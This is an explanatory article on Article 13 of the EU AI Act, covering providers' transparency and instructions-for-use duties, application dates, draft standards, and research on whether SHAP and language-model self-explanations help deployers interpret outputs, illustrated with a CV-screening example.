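# Article 13 of the EU AI Act: transparency and instructions for use for deployers

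## What Article 13 requires, whom it binds and when it applies

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a handful of practices, imposes few requirements on most AI systems and reserves its heaviest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 is one of these. It requires the maker of a high-risk system to ensure that the organisation using it can interpret its output, and to provide instructions for using it properly.

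Suppose a software firm sells an employer a program that scores job applications. The employer has only the scores, so a recruiter who sees that a candidate scored 62 can't tell whether that is a probability of something or a rank, how often good candidates score 62, or whether the program does worse on CVs with a career gap. The software firm has tested the program and knows some of the answers, or could find them out.

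*Recital 72*, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, gives the reason for the rule. Transparency is meant to address the "opacity and complexity of certain AI systems" and to help the organisations that use such systems meet their own obligations under the Act. The recital also calls for transparency before a system reaches the market. An employer comparing two screening programs should be able to see which one suits its legal position, and what uses each maker has ruled out, before it signs a contract.

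### The two duties

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 13*, the official online text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The article has no test or metric for "sufficiently"; it only ties the type and degree of transparency to the obligations that providers and deployers have elsewhere in the Act.

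Under paragraph 2, the system must come with instructions for use, in digital or other form, that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. Paragraph 3 lists the minimum content of these instructions, including the provider's contact details, the system's accuracy and the handling of its logs.

The CV-screening firm needs to satisfy both requirements. A good manual does not make up for scores that nobody can interpret. Even if the scores are easy to read, the program may have an error rate that only the firm has measured, which the recruiter can learn only from the instructions.

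### Provider, deployer and high-risk system

Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be "designed and developed" in a certain way but does not name who must do this. Article 16(a) places the duty on providers, who must ensure that their high-risk systems meet all the requirements in that part of the Act, including Article 13.

The Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. The software firm is the provider, even if a contractor wrote all the code. A deployer, called a "user" in the Commission's 2021 proposal, is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The employer is the deployer. The job applicants are neither, and Article 13 gives them no direct rights. Any protections the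 Act gives them are in other articles.

A firm outside the EU is also a provider if it places its system on the EU market. It must appoint an authorised representative in the Union and list the representative's contact details alongside its own in the instructions.

A deployer can also be a provider. An employer that commissions its own screening software and runs it under its own name is both. Under Article 25, an employer that buys a finished high-risk product becomes its provider by putting its own brand on it or substantially modifying it. Employers are most likely to miss that they also become providers when they use a general-purpose chatbot, which nobody sold as a recruitment tool, to rank applicants. Doing so changes the system's intended purpose, meaning the use for which the original provider meant it, and makes the system high-risk. The employer must then write instructions for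 use even if it is the only user. They form part of the technical documentation, which the authorities can ask to see.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes by which a system becomes high-risk under Article 6. The first applies when the AI system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU laws in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment, such as software that serves as a safety component of a lift. The second applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and migration. The list includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts those that profile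 people. Scoring applicants from their CVs is profiling on any ordinary reading, so the software firm cannot use this exemption.

### The dates

Nobody has to comply with Article 13 yet. According to the European Commission, the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. This gives the CV-screening firm sixteen more months and the lift manufacturer twelve. The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 13. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and none are in that article.

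One consequence is that no authority has enforced the article and no court has interpreted it. Anything said about its effects is a prediction.

Older high-risk systems may be exempt from Article 13. Under Article 111(2), as adopted in 2024, the Act applies to providers and deployers of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2026 only if the design changes significantly after that date. The Annex III rules were due to start that day, and the Commission's omnibus proposal would replace the date with the day the high-risk rules actually begin to apply. Under that wording, a screening program that went on sale in November 2027 could stay on sale without Article 13 instructions until the firm redesigned it. For software with monthly updates, the length of the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change in design, which will probably be disputed. Providers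 and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### How anyone will judge compliance

Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers carry out this assessment themselves for most Annex III uses, including employment. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that it designed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. No outside body checks whether the output of these systems is interpretable. For Annex I products, the third-party assessment already required for the product also covers the AI requirements.

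For a CV-screening program, the first independent opinion on whether it is "sufficiently transparent" will probably come from a national market surveillance authority, some time after the sale. These authorities can demand the documentation, and they can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk and breaches the requirements. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the authority, including an employer who received useless instructions.

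Under Article 99, as adopted in 2024, a provider that breaches its obligations under Article 16, which include complying with Article 13, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €600,000. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

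Providers can choose to follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, a system that complies with it has a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains that public authorities would then have to disprove conformity. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including transparency and the provision of information to users.

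### The state of the guidance in late 2026

No harmonised standard for Article 13 exists yet, and sources from 2026 differ on which draft is meant to become one. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting it within a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229 ("pr" marks a draft). In February 2026 Part 1 still covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for the committee. In March the Serbian standards institute registered a Part 3 titled "Transparency and human oversight", in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By July the Luxembourg standards portal listed logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight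 as Part 3, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

The most likely explanation is that the committee split up the old Part 1 during the spring and some national catalogues kept superseded titles. In the German catalogue, for example, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still gives the title of Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract is entirely about transparency. Accuracy has moved to a Part 4, listed in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft for Article 13 is therefore prEN 18229-2. The item on logs in the instructions for use will probably draw on Part 1 as well, since the draft that iTeh Standards reproduces has its own clause on instructions.

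Part 2 is also behind the other parts. On 28 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC submitted Part 1 to public enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and anyone may comment. DIN's entry for Part 3 shows that the German enquiry on it ran from 7 August to 7 October. DIN lists a draft edition of Part 2 dated January 2027. Its edition of Part 3 was dated September but came out in early August, so the German enquiry on Part 2 may be opening about now. On 3 November, the German technical association VDE was already recommending the Part 2 draft to firms as practical guidance in *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). The draft is a reasonable starting point, but the Part 1 draft is marked "subject to change without notice" on its cover, and firms should assume the same of Part 2.

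Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 13. The draft guidelines it published on 19 May 2026 cover only how to decide whether a system is high-risk. It does not appear to have published guidelines on the requirements since then.

Firms can fairly complain that they have to prepare without a finished standard to measure compliance against. This is a bigger problem for the design duty than for the instructions, because paragraph 3 lists what the instructions must contain, and a competent firm can start drafting them now. But a firm that wants to sell a screening program in December 2027 is settling its design today. If the standard later requires a kind of output the program cannot produce, the firm won't be able to fix that by rewriting the manual.

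The postponement was meant to address this complaint. When the Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, it wanted the high-risk rules to apply only once standards and other support tools were available, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Commission officials attributed the delays in the standards largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The proposal would have answered the complaint almost completely. The law as adopted answers it less well because it sets calendar dates, which do not change if the standards are delayed again.

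It is unclear whether the transparency standard will be ready before the Annex III deadline, but the one precedent is mildly encouraging. The draft on quality management systems failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, yet it was approved by June, as CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records. At that pace, Part 2 could win approval in the summer of 2027, leaving the Commission a few months to review and cite it. The catalogue entry for Part 1 suggests a slower pace, with publication on 30 May 2027, a year after the enquiry began. If Part 2 takes a year from now, it will miss the deadline. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI drafts skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and to hold the comments over for the next version. If Part 2 takes that route, the text now going out for comment may be very close to the one firms have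 to work with.

Providers would still have to comply with Article 13 if the harmonised standards were late. Article 8 requires them to meet the requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", some of which is already published. For example, ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard from 2025, classifies the information different parties need about an AI system. Following it may help a provider persuade an authority that it complies, but does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission can also adopt common specifications under Article 41 if the standards bodies fail to deliver the standards. A delay would affect providers of biometric systems most, because Article 43 lets them assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they must pay an outside body to do it.

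## What "sufficiently transparent" means

Under Article 13(1), a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, use it appropriately and meet their own obligations. In the European Commission's consolidated text, those obligations are the ones in Section 3 of the same chapter. They include following the instructions for use, assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring how it runs.

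A provider therefore can't tell whether its system is transparent enough by examining the system alone. A probability that a radiologist easily understands may mislead a recruiter who has never worked with one. The CV-screening firm has to start from the recruiter's job, which is to decide whom to invite and to notice when a score should be ignored.

*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung et al., 2024) objects that the Act has no "tangible thresholds" for transparency. It quotes the draft wording, but the objection also applies to the final text. The paper warns that compliance could become a box-ticking exercise in which legal formalities replace scientific standards. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) still finds "limited operational guidance" in the Act. It offers a checklist of questions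 for firms that build recruitment software, written with a bank's developers and compliance staff.

A single threshold could hardly suit both a lift and a CV-screening program, and Chung and colleagues themselves call it commendable that the Act leaves the technical details to specialist bodies. That answers the complaint in principle, but the standards and guidelines it depends on are still missing, so for now two careful firms could reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

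### Interpreting an output and explaining it

Interpretability here is the deployer's ability to understand what an output means and what conclusions it supports. Explainability means that it is possible to say why the system produced that output. A recruiter can interpret a candidate's score of 62 if she knows that it is a percentile among this month's applicants. If she also knows that the candidate would have scored 75 with a degree, she has an explanation.

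Researchers define these words differently. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) makes roughly the same distinction, defining explainability as the ability to give reasons for outputs and interpretability as the extent to which people can understand them. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) instead calls a model interpretable if a person can understand it from its own structure, without an added explanation method. Reading "interpret" in Article 13 in this second sense would make the law much stricter, because it would bar opaque models from high-risk uses.

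Some papers read Article 13 broadly, with little support from its text. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) states that the Act "mandates explainability" for high-risk systems, and *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes Article 13 to require explanations good enough for contesting decisions. Article 13 never mentions contesting a decision, and paragraph 1 does not use the word "explain". Explanation appears only in paragraph 3, which requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output, so the lawmakers evidently expected some systems to have no such capability.

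Paragraph 3 also has a separate item on information for interpreting the output, which would be redundant if interpreting and explaining were the same thing. This is better evidence than the words "where applicable", which also appear in the item on interpretation. They don't make interpretable output optional there, since paragraph 1 requires it of every high-risk system.

Before the Act was adopted, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, asked legislators to say in the final text whether explainability was a separate duty or one component of transparency. They thought the draft arguably contained no explainability duty. The final text added the two items on explaining and interpreting outputs, which suggests that a system may offer explanations as part of being transparent. But the text does not settle the matter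 explicitly, and a court could still hold that deployers cannot use certain outputs appropriately without reasons for them.

### The argument that opaque models cannot comply

A good deal depends on the answer, because the broad reading leads to an argument against every opaque model, meaning one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Large neural networks are the usual example. The argument has four premises:

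1. Deployers must be able to interpret a system's outputs.
2. They cannot do so without knowing why the system produced them.
3. An opaque model offers reasons only through post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output.
4. Post-hoc explanations are unreliable.

If all four are true, no opaque model can comply with Article 13, and much of current AI is unusable in hiring or medical diagnosis.

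The first premise is close to the wording of the law, which requires less than it first appears to. The provider must *enable* interpretation, so it is not in breach if a recruiter ignores the manual and misreads a score of 62. "Sufficiently" also allows for some things the deployer will never understand. Still, a score that no competent recruiter could interpret would breach the article on any reading.

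The second premise is the weakest. On the narrower reading, it is enough to know what a score means and how often it is wrong. Suppose the instructions state that a score of 62 means an estimated 62% chance that an experienced recruiter would shortlist the candidate, that recruiters shortlisted about six in ten past applicants with such scores, and that the program underrates people with career gaps. The employer can use that score sensibly without knowing how the program arrived at it, as doctors do with many laboratory tests.

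The objection is that an error rate describes a group, while the recruiter has to decide about one person. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override an output. If the program scored a candidate 62 because it misread a date, the average error rate won't reveal that, but a list of reasons might. The objection is fair, and I don't expect wording alone to defeat it. But it assumes that the reasons are true and that people given reasons catch more mistakes. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

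A deployer may also want reasons for a system's output because it owes some affected people an explanation. However, that duty is in Chapter IX, and Article 13(1) refers only to the obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III.

### Models that state their own reasons

The third premise does not account for language models, which will justify a score in fluent prose if asked. Punzi and colleagues consider recruitment software built on another company's language model, where the firm selling the software may struggle to get technical information about the model. A paragraph of reasons generated by the model is a tempting substitute for that information.

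The reasons are useful only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that mattered, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. In its example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job and favours a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man by 74% to 26%. If the model cited only her problem-solving skills when her sex had also affected the score, the explanation would be incomplete, and the employer would not learn that sex had played a part.

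*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether such self-explanations help other models predict what a language model will do. They generally did, but about 7% of the explanations from frontier models were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor given the explanation made the wrong prediction. For two small open-weight models, the figure was about 15%. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and causing the deaths of four women by acting. It did nothing, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Predictors that relied on this principle got its behaviour wrong.

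If the 7% rate carried over to recruitment, 70 of every 1,000 applicants would come with a seriously misleading justification, and the recruiter would have no way of knowing which 70. The true rate may be higher. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuited to self-explanations, and that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. The third premise is therefore false as stated, since a language model can offer reasons without a separate method. But this helps a provider little if those reasons are in doubt.

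### SHAP and the reliability of post-hoc explanations

Most of the evidence for the fourth premise concerns methods such as SHAP, one of the most popular. SHAP splits a single prediction into contributions from each feature, such as age or blood pressure:

f(x₀) = Φ₁(x₀) + Φ₂(x₀) + … + Φₙ(x₀) + E(f(X))

Here f(x₀) is the model's prediction for one patient, E(f(X)) is the average prediction, and each Φ is the SHAP value of one feature. The SHAP values add up exactly to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

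*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor using a model that predicts chronic heart disease. Her patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is -0.22, so age accounts for a drop of 0.22 relative to the average prediction. She then looks at a plot of SHAP values for many patients. Most patients around 43 have values between roughly -0.3 and -0.1, while the value for a 53-year-old is zero. She naturally concludes that the model would give her patient a higher risk if he were ten years older.

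That conclusion can be wrong. In one case that Günther and colleagues plot, the SHAP values for age rise with age across a patient and the 50 most similar patients. Yet when they vary only that patient's age, the predicted risk falls as age rises.

This can happen because the plot displays only the contribution of age, and changing the age can also change the contributions of other features. In an invented example, the average prediction is 0.50, age contributes -0.22 and chest pain during exercise contributes +0.45, which add up to a prediction of 0.73. If the same patient were ten years older, age would contribute 0, but the contribution of chest pain would drop to +0.15. The predicted risk would then be 0.65, which is 0.08 lower even though the age contribution rose by 0.22.

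The doctor's reading is safe only if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. Few useful models are additive everywhere, though many may come close within a group of similar patients. She can't tell from the SHAP values which kind of model she has.

Günther and colleagues propose that the provider check this and report the result on an explanation card. For SHAP, the card plots the values for 50 similar patients and adds two dotted lines that bound how far the prediction moves when only age changes. The doctor may read the plot as a guide to how the prediction responds to age only if the lines are close together. The card also states in words which conclusions the explanation supports, so the doctor doesn't have to work them out.

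Deployers need such guidance. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians mostly liked SHAP displays, and many felt that the explanations matched their clinical experience, though one admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most found the display intuitive after a brief explanation, which is slightly worrying because the intuitive reading can be wrong. A provider that ships SHAP plots without guidance may leave deployers worse at interpreting the output than before. It is unknown whether the cards prevent this, because Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. They also concede that the SHAP card is rather technical.

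A second problem arises when features are correlated, and a card cannot remove it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features by importance can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, in the sense of ranking every feature. Its example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Because the two carry much of the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next an equally good model that relies mainly on debt-to-income ratio. A ranking that stays the same across both models is wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to declare the two features tied.

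The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found this instability in 68% of them. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models cuts the reversals to below 1%, but some features are then reported as tied. The theorem matters less for Article 13 than its title suggests, because a deployer normally uses one fixed model, and SHAP computes its values correctly for that model. It does matter when the provider retrains the model. A recruiter who was told in March that the program mainly rewards experience could be told in April, after retraining, that it mainly rewards seniority, even though the scores had hardly changed.

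Different explanation methods can also give different explanations of the same model. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's prediction and got four different explanations. One version of SHAP gave the first feature a large role, while another method, DiCE, put the most weight on the ninth. They conclude that whoever supplies an explanation can pick the one that suits them, which makes post-hoc explanations unfit for disputes, such as one over a refused loan. They are less worried about cooperative settings, such as a company building a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. The relationship between provider and deployer under Article 13 is closer to this second kind, so their harshest criticism only partly applies, though a provider selling a system still has reasons to make it look sensible to the buyer.

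### A ranking that puts SHAP first

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) is more favourable to SHAP. It scores ten explanation methods against several articles of the Act, and SHAP came first for Articles 13 and 14 together, with 0.84 out of 1. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build if-then rules, scored 0.70. Partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction varies with a feature, scored 0.65.

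These numbers come from expert judgement. The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it misses features that mattered and whether similar cases get similar explanations. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. A legal expert among them determined which properties each article requires. For Articles 13 and 14, these properties concern faithfulness and robustness, and brevity adds nothing to the score. SHAP's faithfulness ratings of 5, 5 and 3 give a weighted average of 0.88, and its two robustness ratings of 4 give 0.80. The mean of these two scores is 0.84.

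Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores do not prove compliance. The underlying ratings are qualitative and meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set, and the result depends on how carefully a firm implements the method. The Act also sets no minimum score against which to judge the 0.84.

SHAP's 4 for stability is the rating most open to challenge, since Günther and colleagues show a case in which very similar patients have SHAP values of opposite sign. Lowering that rating to 2 would reduce SHAP's total to 0.74, still in first place. Lowering it to 1 would reduce the total to 0.69, just behind RuleSHAP. SHAP may well be the best of these tools, but it could still be unreliable when nobody has checked the conditions under which it works. The fourth premise holds for unchecked explanations, but it is too sweeping for a provider that checks those conditions and reports the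 results.

### Whether reasons help professionals catch mistakes

The objection to the narrower reading was that a deployer needs to see the reasons for an individual output to tell whether it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant randomised experiment. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

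The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 points above the group given the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping radiologists detect errors.

The figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases when they saw the list of five, in 30% when they saw the reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when they saw the plain diagnosis. The reasoning was much safer than the list, but no better than almost no explanation. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not, although an advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

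Supporting material can also make AI errors harder to reject. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought none of the citations supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept it in 8 of 23. The counts are small, and the physicians' own judgement, not random assignment, determined the groups. Still, the pattern is familiar, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that almost every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from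 bad.

These results make it harder to argue that appropriate use requires the AI to give reasons. They don't establish the alternative, because neither experiment had a group that learned how often the AI was wrong on similar cases. Someone should run that comparison before the standard is final. The narrower reading fits the text better, and it allows an opaque model to comply. The CV-screening firm may use one if it defines what a score of 62 means, measures how often such scores are wrong and tells the recruiter both. It probably doesn't comply if it leaves the score undefined and has the program print a persuasive paragraph beside it.

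## What the instructions for use must contain

In the instructions for use, the CV-screening firm tells the recruiter what its scores mean and how often they are wrong. Günther and colleagues describe these instructions as a familiar transparency tool in EU product safety law. Article 13(2) requires the information in them to be concise, complete, correct and clear, as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers.

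The requirements that instructions be "concise" and "complete" can conflict. If the CV-screening firm reports every test it ran, no recruiter will read the result, but if it prints only one page of highlights, it will omit something that matters to somebody. The requirement that the information be "relevant" can resolve this conflict. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* points out that the instructions overlap heavily with the technical documentation but have different readers. The full record can therefore stay in the technical documentation, and the instructions are complete if they contain everything the deployer needs for its own tasks.

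Readers also have to be able to find the information. In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) turned the items in Article 13(3) into twelve section headings and showed them to 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers. Each participant got two of 24 questions about a medical AI device and chose the heading most likely to hold the answer. On the question about protection against intruders, 71% chose the same heading, but only 44% did on the question about which patients the device is not recommended for. For 16 of the 24 questions, the most popular heading received about half the answers or fewer.

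Confusion over a few of the questions, such as whether the device shows advertisements, is harmless because Article 13 doesn't cover them, but it clearly does cover the question about unsuitable patients. The groups also had different priorities. Health professionals ranked information on underrepresented patient types second out of 24, while IT workers ranked it sixteenth. Spagnolli and colleagues recommend adding a navigation layer that puts each group's priorities first and points to other documents for detail. The CV-screening firm could write two pages for recruiters and put the server requirements in an annex for the IT department.

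### The twelve items

The provider owes some of the items in paragraph 3 in every case and others only under a condition.

| Item | Content | When owed | CV-screening example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identity and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | Always; representative "where applicable" | The firm's name, address and support line |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Always | Shortlisting applicants for office jobs |
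| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with accuracy metrics and circumstances that may affect them | Always | Error rates; the effect of badly scanned CVs |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Always | Recruiters rejecting low scorers unread |
| (b)(iv) | Capabilities for explaining the output | "Where applicable" | A display of what raised or lowered a score |
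| (b)(v) | Performance for specific persons or groups | "When appropriate" | Error rates for people with career gaps |
| (b)(vi) | Input specifications, or other relevant information on training, validation and test data | "When appropriate" | Accepted languages and file types; who was in the test |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting and using the output | "Where applicable" | What a score of 62 means |
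| (c) | Changes the provider planned before the first conformity assessment | "If any" | Retraining every quarter |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including aids to interpretation | Always | How to override a score |
| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | Always | Server requirements; update schedule |
| (f) | Mechanisms for collecting, storing and interpreting logs | "Where relevant" | How to export and read past scores |

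The Act does not define these conditions. "Where applicable" looks like a question of fact, such as whether a program has an explanation feature. "When appropriate" leaves more to the provider's judgement, and it applies to performance for specific groups and information about data, the two items a firm may least want to publish.

AESIA's *Transparency guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from the Spanish AI supervisor, goes through the items one by one and sometimes recommends more than the law requires. Under contact details, it recommends a channel through which deployers can file and track requests. In its example, a doctor who sees an insulin pump propose an unusual dose opens a request with the provider. Such a channel is good practice, but a provider that gave only its name and contact details would satisfy item (a).

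AESIA also reads item (c) as a duty to keep deployers informed of changes to the system, but the wording covers only changes that the provider had planned by the time of the first conformity assessment. Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning after its sale can undergo such changes without a new assessment, so the deployer needs to know about them when it buys the system. Item (c) does not cover unplanned changes, but the provider would still have to revise any figures they made false, because paragraph 2 requires the instructions to be correct.

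### One program, two success rates

Suppose the CV-screening program accepts everyone above a certain score. The firm tests it on 2,000 suitable and 2,000 unsuitable applicants. It accepts 1,800 of the suitable ones and 200 of the unsuitable ones, so 90% of the people it accepts are suitable.

An employer then uses it on 1,000 applicants, of whom only 100 are suitable. At the same error rates, the program accepts 90 of the 100 suitable applicants and 90 of the 900 unsuitable ones. Just half of the 180 people it accepts are suitable. The program is no worse than it was in the test, but the employer has far more unsuitable applicants for it to wrongly accept. If p is the proportion of applicants who are suitable, then:

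share of accepted applicants who are suitable = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

This gives 90% when p is 0.5 and 50% when p is 0.1.

Item (b)(ii) covers the error rates, because it requires the accuracy metrics as well as the level of accuracy. It should also cover the drop to 50%, since a small proportion of suitable applicants is a foreseeable circumstance that affects accuracy. But a firm could avoid reporting the drop by choosing a different metric. The program makes the correct decision for 90% of applicants both in the test and at the employer, where it gets 90 suitable and 810 unsuitable applicants right. A firm that reported only this figure could say that accuracy had not changed. The employer would then have to rely on item (b)(vii), arguing that nobody can interpret "accepted" without knowing how often it means "suitable". Item (b)(vi) covers the fact that half the test applicants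 were suitable.

The overall miss rate of 10% can also obscure a difference between groups. Suppose that 1,600 of the suitable applicants had unbroken careers and 400 had a career gap. The program missed 128 of the first group, or 8%, and 72 of the second, or 18%. Item (b)(v) would require the instructions to disclose this difference if disclosure is "appropriate", and it is hard to see why it would not be for a program that decides who gets an interview. Item (b)(iii) also applies, without that condition. Women are more likely than men to have career gaps, so a known weakness with such CVs may lead to discrimination, which is a risk to fundamental rights.

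The group figures are probably the most valuable part of the manual, because the employer can hardly discover them for itself. It interviews the people the program accepts and soon notices that half are unsuitable, but it never meets the 820 people the program rejects. Ten of those are suitable, and the employer would have to interview about 82 rejected applicants to find one of them.

For the item on data, the European Society of Radiology suggests in *Guiding AI in radiology* that providers use model cards, short summaries that include the age, gender, ethnicity and other illnesses of the people in the training data. Punzi and colleagues suggest that recruitment firms describe the CVs their system is designed for and the languages and demographic groups their evaluation data covers. An employer with many applicants who write in Polish could then see whether anyone had tested the system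 on Polish CVs.

### What the instructions do in law

Article 26 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use each system according to its instructions. They must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they are required to carry out a data protection impact assessment, they must use the information provided under Article 13 to do so.

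Missing information in the instructions therefore makes the system harder to monitor. If the firm states only that 90% of accepted applicants are suitable, an employer that finds only 50% are suitable will think the program is broken. If the firm supplies the formula, the employer can calculate that 50% is normal for its applicants and that 30% would be a warning sign.

If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

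The instructions also help determine whether the system is high-risk. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission determines the intended purpose from the instructions, sales material and technical documentation together. If a firm presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the firm's examples show recruiters using the tool.

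An employer that becomes a provider by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants depends on the chatbot's maker for information. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, requires the maker to help, including by supplying technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The maker is exempt if it clearly specified that the chatbot was not to be changed into a high-risk system. The employer would then have to write instructions for a chatbot it knows very little about.

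A deployer that changes a system's intended purpose becomes a provider only if the system was not already high-risk. The CV-screening program is already high-risk, so an employer that uses it to select surgeons, when it was intended for office jobs, does not become a provider in this way. The employer does, however, breach its duty to follow the instructions.

### Whether providers can write themselves out of trouble

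These rules give providers a reason to write narrow instructions. The CV-screening firm could make almost any failure the employer's fault by declaring its program fit for use only where half the applicants are suitable, only for people with unbroken careers, and only if a recruiter reads every CV in full.

Some makers of medical AI already write intended-use statements that contradict themselves, and many more write vague ones. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) examined the statements of 139 radiology products CE-marked under medical device law. Of these, 56 contained disclaimers, and in 13 the disclaimer conflicted with what the product claimed to do. One tool listed suspected findings on chest X-rays and marked where they were, yet its maker said it was not intended as a diagnostic device. Only 29 statements named the intended patients,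 and only 7 covered all six points the researchers looked for, such as the intended user and the setting.

The Act addresses narrow instructions by extending item (b)(iii) to reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. Recital 65, which Punzi and colleagues reproduce, explains that this includes uses expected from "readily predictable human behaviour". Employers buy screening software to avoid reading every CV, so a provider that tells them to read every CV can predict that they won't.

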